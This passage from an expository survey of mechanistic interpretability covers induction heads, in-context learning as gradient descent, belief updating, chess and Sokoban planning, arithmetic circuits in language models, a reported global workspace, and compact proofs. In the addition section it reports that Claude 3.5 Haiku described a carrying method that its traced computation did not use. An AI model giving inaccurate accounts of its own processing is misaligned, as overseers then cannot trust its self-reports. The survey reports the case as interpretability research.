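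Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both. But heads of each kind also tend to score fairly high for the other, so removing one group disables part of the other. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that the heads with the largest effect on such tasks in GPT-J include both induction heads and heads that don't show the induction pattern.

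Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing only the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing only the function-vector heads still reduced it considerably.

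Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from two meanings of "in-context learning". Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot learning, which is how well a model picks up a task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt also used this older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in their mid-sized and larger models, though the difference shrank as model size increased.

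*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three more models, and that removing induction heads does more damage later in the text. The two models that had gained layers during training or reused layers in a loop relied on induction heads more than the standard one did.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then takes over.

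Induction heads therefore implement a general method that large models learn even though their training text was not designed to teach it. But larger models seem to depend on these heads less for few-shot learning, the kind of in-context learning that looks most like intelligence. The heads that matter more for few-shot learning have no equally short description. The ablations show which heads these are, but not how they identify the task or how later layers carry it out.

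This fits the compact-pieces view better than the rediscovery view. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that these models contain compact circuits alongside memorised fragments and shallow heuristics.

### Gradient descent inside the prompt

Repeating an earlier continuation is a limited kind of learning. A more ambitious proposal is that a transformer fits a small model to the examples in its prompt by gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks. Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single attention layer can compute the result of one such step while its own weights stay fixed.

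Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, followed by a query x_q. The small model predicts y = W·x, and its error is half the average squared difference between its predictions and the answers. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If W starts at zero, only the answers remain inside the brackets, and the prediction for the query after one step is

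prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

An attention head can compute this sum if it multiplies each example's input by the query to get a score, then adds up the answers weighted by those scores. The attention has to be linear, meaning that it skips the usual step of converting the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1.

For example, suppose the rule is y = 2x, with examples at x = 1 and x = 2, a query of 3 and a step size of 0.4. The answers are 2 and 4, and the scores are 3 and 6. The prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is the correct answer.

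However, the right step size depends on the examples, so a layer with a fixed step size can only suit a typical prompt. If the second example were at x = 3, with the answer 6, the same calculation would give 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 6 × 9) = 12, which is twice the right answer.

To test whether training produces this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer of linear attention on prompts that each gave ten examples of a new random rule. The layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, and averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together.

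Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with as many steps as the network had layers. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step. For five layers, they had to tune ten extra numbers to get a close match.

When the researchers presented inputs and answers as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Its first layer seemed to copy each answer next to its input, much as the earlier head in an induction circuit marks B with A. The researchers suggest that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

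According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), researchers later proved that one gradient step is the best solution for a single layer of linear attention when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The proof strengthens the result, but it also supports the task-structure view, because if the task and the network's design together determine the best solution, it isn't surprising that training finds it.

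It is much less clear that language models learn this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the existence of suitable weights doesn't mean that training on ordinary text produces them. The small networks were trained only on regression prompts, while a language model's training text has no such fixed format. The hand-built weights also have to change with the number of examples, and nobody has explained how that would happen in a language model.

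Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. At that model's size, two of the hand-built matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and the same computation can have few zeros when written in different coordinates.

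Their argument from the order of the examples is more serious. Gradient descent on an average error gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to order, as Shen and colleagues confirmed by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders. This rules out gradient descent on an average error as an exact account of that model, but it doesn't rule out every variant of gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* describes analyses in which a transformer that reads from left to right carries out an online version, which uses the examples one at a time. With a fixed step size, though, this version may never settle on the best fit.

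Even the small networks may learn something narrower than a general method for fitting lines. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that transformers trained on regression prompts failed when the distribution of prompts changed, in ways that reflected their training data. This is good evidence that they don't compute the exact best fit. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they use gradient descent, which also fails when its step size doesn't suit the inputs.

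The evidence that networks learn from context by gradient descent is strong for small networks built and trained for regression, but the idea is unproven for language models. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between the two processes an open hypothesis, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, describes the idea that each layer performs one step of gradient descent as still debated.

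### When a network learns the general method

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) investigated what makes a network learn a general method when it could memorise instead. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain moves between ten states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

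It could do this in two main ways. It could count what had followed earlier visits to the current state, which works for any chain. Or it could identify which training chain had produced the sequence and use the probabilities it had learned for that chain. The second method predicts well from a shorter sequence but fails on a new chain.

The number of chains determined which method the network learned. With few chains, it learned to recall. With many, it suddenly learned to count, using a version of the induction head that pools all the earlier matches instead of copying one. With an intermediate number, it first learned to count, then switched to recall with further training. The order is reversed in modular addition, where the general rule replaces the memorised table.

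Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for the two methods. The recall circuit builds a summary of the whole sequence and uses it to adjust what later layers do. Cruder versions of both methods, which use only how often each state occurs, appeared at other points in training.

If this result holds for other networks, they should learn general methods when their data are too varied to memorise. Internet text is extremely varied, which may explain why induction heads form so reliably in language models. But language models can also memorise a great deal, so the result gives some reason to expect a single model to use both general methods and memorisation.

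### Updating a belief

Working out which chain produced a sequence is a simple case of Bayesian inference. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, and each new observation raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well. The problem is harder in a hidden Markov process, because the hidden state keeps changing and the network receives only the tokens the process emits.

Suppose a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin flip, and repeats these three steps forever. An observer who starts at a random point gives a probability of 1/3 to the process being at each step. If the first token is a 1, it came either from the fixed 1 or from the coin, and the fixed 1 was twice as likely to produce it. So the next step is the coin flip with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, only the coin could have produced it,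 so the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point inside a triangle, and each token moves the point. For some processes, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the tokens of a process of this kind with three hidden states. They did not give the network the hidden states or Bayes' rule. When they fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle, the mapped activity reproduced the fractal, which became clearer as training went on.

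A network that predicts perfectly has to distinguish histories that lead to different futures, so its activity must contain some version of the ideal belief. It is more surprising that a linear map can recover the belief's shape, because the theory doesn't require the belief to be laid out so neatly.

The network also represented more information than it needed to predict the next token. In the process with the coin, an observer who knows nothing about the current state and an observer who knows that the coin flip is next both give 0 a probability of one half. But only the second observer knows that the token after that will be a 0. Shai and colleagues tested a different process in which distinct beliefs give the same next-token prediction. They found that the transformer still represented those beliefs separately, though they had to combine its activity across layers to see this.

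In Othello, by contrast, networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same moves. One difference is that Vafa and colleagues tested what networks use for a new task, while Shai and colleagues tested what a probe can read from a network's activations.

An ideal observer updates the belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues worked out the best parallel approximation for a single attention layer. This approximation produces a distorted version of the ideal shape, and they found the same distortion in trained networks. Later layers then brought the representation closer to the ideal. The network's design therefore affects its algorithm even when probability theory determines the right answer.

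Bayesian belief updating is the best candidate so far for a part of a theory of intelligence that a trained network has learned on its own, since it applies to any subject. But the evidence comes mainly from small transformers trained on artificial processes with a few hidden states. Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text, so researchers can't calculate the ideal shape to compare with a language model's activity.

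### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The network also plays well by itself, and in 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues investigated whether it looks ahead internally. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine what it stores at each square.

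They used puzzles in which the right first move depends on a particular reply and second move. In one experiment, they replaced the activity at a single square with activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much the network's preference for the right first move fell. Replacing the activity at the square where the second move would land had an unusually large effect, although no piece had moved there yet. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the network's own best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

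Jenner and colleagues selected positions in which the network rates a single line of play as best, so these results don't cover chess in general. They show look-ahead, meaning that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Search also requires a procedure that generates alternatives and compares them.

In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz reported that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, with similar mechanisms at each distance, and that it considers more than one line of play. But he also found that this behaviour depends heavily on the position.

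Elias Sandmann and colleagues read out the move the network would choose at each layer. Play improved from layer to layer, but the middle layers sometimes found a puzzle's solution that later layers overrode, apparently in favour of safer moves. A textbook search program would not discard a winning line it had already found.

People built Leela's network to win games, and it plays strongly, so this look-ahead isn't an artefact of a network designed for interpretability. However, the network has learned only chess, and nobody has reduced its look-ahead to a procedure short enough to replace it. The evidence shows that the network does look ahead, but a good deal of what it does seems more like heuristics.

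### Planning in Sokoban

The most complete account of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires planning.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games that learns only from reward and has no built-in planner. It can repeat its computation several times before each move. It solved more levels when they gave it extra steps of computation at the start, as we would expect if it used those steps to plan.

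In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves by training linear probes on the network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board that the agent had not yet taken. The researchers could steer the agent onto a different route by editing the activity to contain that route, so the plans influence its behaviour. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, as in bidirectional search, a standard method in computer science.

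Later in 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of how a network of this kind, with only 1.29 million weights, builds its plans. Each direction of movement has its own channels, which are grids with one number per square. Small sets of weights extend a route from one square to the next, forwards or backwards. When two routes compete, the network keeps the one with stronger activity. It also uses the strength of this activity to abandon routes that lead nowhere.

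This is much closer to a short algorithm than anything researchers have found in Othello-GPT. A likely reason is that the Sokoban network, unlike a transformer, applies the same weights at every square and repeats the computation, so it can use one general rule wherever a route needs extending.

Even so, its method differs from textbook search. A standard program stores a complete description of each position it considers, but this network plans for each box separately, and each of its layers keeps its own version of the plan. The weights that extend a route also encode how boxes move in Sokoban. Someone adapting the method to chess could keep the idea of growing routes from both ends, but would have to replace nearly everything the network learned.

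## Arithmetic and other mechanisms traced in large language models

The networks that researchers have reverse-engineered most fully each learned a single task, such as modular addition or pushing boxes onto targets. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, and sums are a tiny part of what it has to predict. Addition is still a good place to look for the clean structure of small networks inside large ones, because it has a short exact procedure, small networks learn a known Fourier algorithm for modular addition, and several teams have analyzed how the same few language models add.

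Two of these teams came to conclusions that sound contradictory. One reported that language models add with a bag of heuristics, and the other that they use trigonometry.

### Thousands of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J (released in 2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and the versions of Llama 3 (2024) with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Every number was small enough to be a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

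To find the circuit, the researchers ran a model on one problem and replaced the activity of a single part with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the first answer less likely and the second more likely, the part mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the model work out the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

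Most of the neurons turned out to be unnecessary too. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough, which comes to 3,200 for each operation over 16 layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active and found several recognisable patterns:

- One of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180.
- One of them leaves a certain remainder, for example because it is even.
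- One of them has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- The two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such a neuron can raise the score of 0.
- In division, the result is one of two to four particular numbers.

A neuron in the 25th of the model's 32 layers responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers from 130 to 160, and a third raises the scores of answers that end in 8. For 226 − 68, each neuron raises the scores of many wrong answers, but 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise.

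The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activate the neuron most and the problems that the rule covers, so many neurons follow their rules loosely. Even so, removing all the neurons matched to one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons matched to a particular problem lowered accuracy more. In Pythia, removing 25 of them per layer brought it close to zero.

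The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but their neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the models to fail on problems that too few rules covered.

They also examined saved copies of Pythia from different points in its training. Heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest copy that was reasonably good at arithmetic, and more of the final set of heuristics appeared gradually in later copies. These copies showed nothing like the cleanup phase in modular addition, where an exact rule replaced the memorised answers.

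This looks like strong support for the compact-pieces view. The rule for addition fits in one sentence, but describing the mechanism requires listing thousands of neurons, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation are unique to that operation. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose the patterns by inspecting neurons, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on models. A list of what each neuron responds to could also miss a simpler structure in the neurons' inputs.

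### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from those signals. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With instructions in the prompt, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They first looked at how GPT-J represents a number on its own. A Fourier transform of its activity showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. There was also a component that grows steadily with the number. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, the shape of a spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a generalised version with four circles:

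activity for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine numbers, which the matrix C turns into the 4,096 numbers of GPT-J's residual stream. C is the same for every a. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even.

To test whether the model uses the helix, researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity at that number with the activity the helix formula predicts for the right one. At the layer where the effect was largest, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the real activity for the right number raised it by 8.34, so the formula recovered about 86% of the effect. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, which makes it unlikely that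 the formula works just because it is flexible.

The helix explains less about other kinds of arithmetic. For multiplication by 1.5, it recovered 5.16 out of 7.86, while a generic nine-dimensional summary recovered 6.65. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

They then proposed that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b described the activity at the last position better than a generic summary with 27 dimensions.

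The evidence extends to individual neurons. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts when the researchers kept about 1% of its neurons and replaced the rest with their averages. They then fitted a sum of waves in a, b and a + b to the input of each of the neurons they kept. Replacing the real inputs with these fitted ones preserved roughly 75% of the model's performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark know which layers perform the most important step, turning the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but not how they do it. They suspect that the models use the angle-addition identities, but they couldn't isolate that computation. The helix for a + b had less influence on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than on those of the other two. They acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods that work together.

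### How the rules and the waves fit together

Both accounts can describe the same neuron. A neuron responds mainly when the weighted total of its inputs is large enough. If the inputs include a wave with period 10, the weighted total can be largest when the sum ends in 5, and a plot of the neuron's activity will show a rule about the last digit. A wave with a longer period can produce a rule about a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues accepted that Fourier features matter but regarded them as only part of the mechanism.

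*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this combination. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model added 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converted 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months on a circle, which suggested that the model would instead move six places round a circle of 12.

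Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to produce the total from the months question, such as 14 for six months after August. Sometimes it produced 114, perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit. The model often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. When the activity came from months questions it had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the model produced the correct total 63% of the time.

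Most of this addition takes place in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that the model reuses for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer only reduced it to 86%. The rest of the model stayed in place, so these neurons aren't a complete mechanism for addition, but they perform most of this step.

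The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds in a repeating pattern and writes to the circle with the same period. On questions about time, for example, one neuron with period 5 multiplies two inputs. One input responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Alone, this neuron is a heuristic that covers only some questions, but the outputs of the neurons with period 5 add up to an arrow on the circle, and its direction gives the remainder of the whole sum when divided by 5.

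So the heuristics are more organised than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. We can describe the 28 neurons by giving the periods and the rule that each group follows, which is shorter than listing unrelated patterns. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not explain how it converts 14 to February. They also suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 hurt performance most on sums of two large numbers.

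The result fits poorly with the simplest form of the task-structure view. Small transformers readily learn to add modulo 12, which is exactly the task that a question about months poses. Llama 3.1 8B uses a longer method, and Feucht and colleagues found that it can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12 at all. A model that has to answer all kinds of questions presumably gains more from one reusable adder than from an ideal method for each task.

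Other evidence suggests that the reuse extends to different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, on the same problems written as equations, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats and mostly followed the same types of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

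They take this to mean that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The correction is weaker evidence than the overlap, because they copied activity from layers where a probe can already read the answer, so some of the improvement may come from copying the answer itself.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They traced its computations in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in an earlier Claude model that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers raised the feature's activity to ten times its normal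 maximum, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs to see how features affect one another. They replace the model's neurons with a more readable stand-in made of features, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the output, and remove the weak connections. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about how the model processed one prompt. They test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph.

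For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main paths. One used approximate values to estimate the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits. It included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, much like an entry in a memorised addition table, which gave a final digit of 5. Later features combined the two results into 95. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text without an explicit sum, such as a citation where the year of publication depends on a journal's age and volume number.

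A helix could support the same split. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, the same direction as 180, which is the position for 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and they add up to 342 degrees, the position for 95. But neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly noisy model might only narrow the answer to between 91 and 99. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. Nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets its two paths from a helix, but the example shows why several imprecise signals can be enough for an exact answer.

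When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponded to these steps. The model had learned to add and had separately learned, from human-written text, how people explain addition. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm it uses.

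The addition case is one of the successes of attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successful graphs capture only part of the mechanism. That fraction is their own judgement of a single method. The published examples show that a model contains some readable mechanisms, but they aren't a fair sample of everything it does.

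### Where the waves come from

The rediscovery view seems to gain some support if models with very different designs represent numbers by the same waves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every trained system they examined. The systems ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and included non-transformer models and older methods that learn only one vector per word.

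But the same periods also appeared without a model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, so the counts peak at regular intervals. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to these counts, which removed any connection between the numbers and the words around them. A transformer trained on the result still learned the waves.

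Fu and colleagues distinguish between containing a wave and representing remainders usefully. They trained several networks of about 300 million weights each on the same 10 billion tokens, then used linear probes to read each number's remainder when divided by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on an LSTM, an older design, even though the LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10.

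A strong wave guarantees only a difference between averages. The average vector for numbers ending in 3 may differ clearly from the average for numbers ending in 4, while the vectors within each group are so spread out that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues proved that a wave is necessary for a linear probe to work but not sufficient, however strong it is. They criticise earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring a usable structure from the waves alone. This criticism seems less damaging to the modular addition result than to studies of number vectors, because Nanda and colleagues also tested their formula by ablation.

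The usable structure appeared under fewer conditions. The transformer given randomised numbers scored no better than chance, and shorter contexts or fewer numbers per passage also reduced the scores. In models trained only on addition, the result depended on how numbers were split into tokens. When a number took several tokens, each covering three digits, the model had to add modulo 1,000 and learned circular representations. When every number was a single token, the result varied with the training method and the random starting weights.

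Language models share decimal notation and learn from similar text, which weakens their agreement as evidence for a general principle. A model trained on the writings of people who counted in twelves would probably learn different periods. The waves may not be their only representation of numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) cites evidence that language models also arrange numbers by size on a logarithmic scale, which spaces small numbers more widely than large ones.

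A model can also represent numbers well without having a general procedure for adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a case in which models' internal representation of last digits improved but their accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. Someone who knows column addition can apply it to numbers of any length. However, a model could also fail on longer numbers because it doesn't represent them correctly, so the test doesn't measure only the procedure. None of these studies covers models that write out their working one digit at a time. Such a model may follow a general method in the text that it can't carry out in a single step.

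### A workspace for deliberate thought

Arithmetic is a narrow test of whether language models contain anything useful to a theory of intelligence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) makes a much broader claim. In it, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report finding a global workspace, a structure previously proposed in a theory of human cognition.

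According to global workspace theory, most of what the brain does is automatic and specialised. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. People can talk about this information, keep it in mind and reason with it. The theory says that this wide availability is what makes the information conscious.

To look for something similar in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures the average effect of internal activity on what the model eventually writes, across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. The researchers call the resulting set of representations,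 which lies in a band of intermediate layers, the J-space.

They report five properties that a workspace should have:

- The model can report what is in the J-space.
- It can bring a concept into the J-space on request and keep it there.
- The J-space carries the intermediate steps when the model reasons without writing them down.
- Many different later computations can use the same contents.
- Routine processing goes on without it.

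Anthropic illustrates the fourth property with France. Once the concept is in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The evidence for the last property comes from blocking the J-space, after which the model still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The patterns in the J-space also affected performance on reasoning tasks even though they were smaller than other activity in the model.

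Some of the five properties are stronger evidence than others. The lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. The results on flexible use and blocking are more informative, because the definition doesn't imply that the same representations support silent reasoning, or that the model can still hold an ordinary conversation when they are blocked.

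Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, discussed the finding in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey during the research, and the report changed partly in response. This probably made the tests more demanding, but the theory's supporters also helped shape the comparison, so it was not a blind test of the theory.

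The result doesn't settle the popular dispute about consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, argues that the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. Someone can accept that a model has a workspace and still deny that a workspace is enough for consciousness.

A general principle of organisation seems to have appeared without anyone designing it, and this matters more for the dispute about a theory of intelligence. The rediscovery view predicts this kind of finding, which concerns reasoning in general rather than one subject. But the training text consists largely of people's reports and reasoning, so the model may have acquired a human-like organisation by learning to imitate them. The workspace theory is also much less precise than the formula for modular addition. It describes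 how information becomes available to different processes but doesn't specify what those processes compute, and much of Claude's fluency, grammar and factual recall lies outside the workspace.

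## How much of a network a short description accounts for

The mechanisms that researchers have traced in language models leave much of what the models do unexplained. Researchers can measure how messy the rest is using description length, the number of bits in an account plus the bits needed to list its errors.

A network is messy to the extent that a short description of it makes errors that only a much longer one removes. The trigonometric formula for modular addition is short and produces no wrong answers. For a messy network, any short description would leave most of the errors, and each added page would remove only a few more.

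Loss is a more natural measure of error for a language model, which gives probabilities rather than a single answer. One commenter in an online discussion of interpretability proposed that a claim of simplicity is a claim about how much performance an explanation of a given number of bits accounts for. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights has a loss of 2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and predictions made using a 300-kilobyte manual would have a loss of 2.5. The geometric average of the probability given to the right token would be 13.5% with the model and 8.2% with the manual.

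Nobody has written such a manual for any language model, but the hypothetical one takes 2.4 million bits, while the weights take 1.6 trillion at 16 bits each. Because the manual predicts less well, encoding a text with it takes an extra 0.72 bits per token. Counting both the predictor and the encoded text, the manual gives the shorter total for texts of up to about 2.2 trillion tokens, and the weights do for longer ones. So whether a short account is good enough depends partly on how much behaviour it has to cover. A fairer comparison would be between the manual and the smallest network that reaches a loss of 2.5, which might have far fewer than 100 billion weights.

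Counting bits also requires a choice of language. The trigonometric formula is short for a reader who knows cosines, and someone could invent a language in which any given network has a one-letter name. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* accepts description length as a reasonable, though language-dependent, measure of simplicity. In its account, the proofs that short rules generalise well work because there are few short strings. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so one of them is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. This argument works in any language chosen before anyone looks at the data.

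### Proofs as a test of explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between length and error for very small networks. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

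The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the inputs are 5, 20, 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 31.

Gross and colleagues used this account to prove that the networks are accurate. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

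| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (run every input) | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The head finds the answer by attending to one number | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole mechanism | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof is short because an attention head averages what it copies. Roughly, if the largest number wins against each competitor separately, it also wins against a mixture of them. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one competitor. The same number of operations, counted the same way, would be enough to run the network directly on about four of the 16.8 million inputs.

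Shortening the proofs further weakened the guarantees, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed less than 30%. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely, but closeness of fit explained at most 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an interview with Daniel Filan, Gross said the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way to measure how much an explanation compresses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity for any mechanistic explanation, however it was found.

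### Structureless noise

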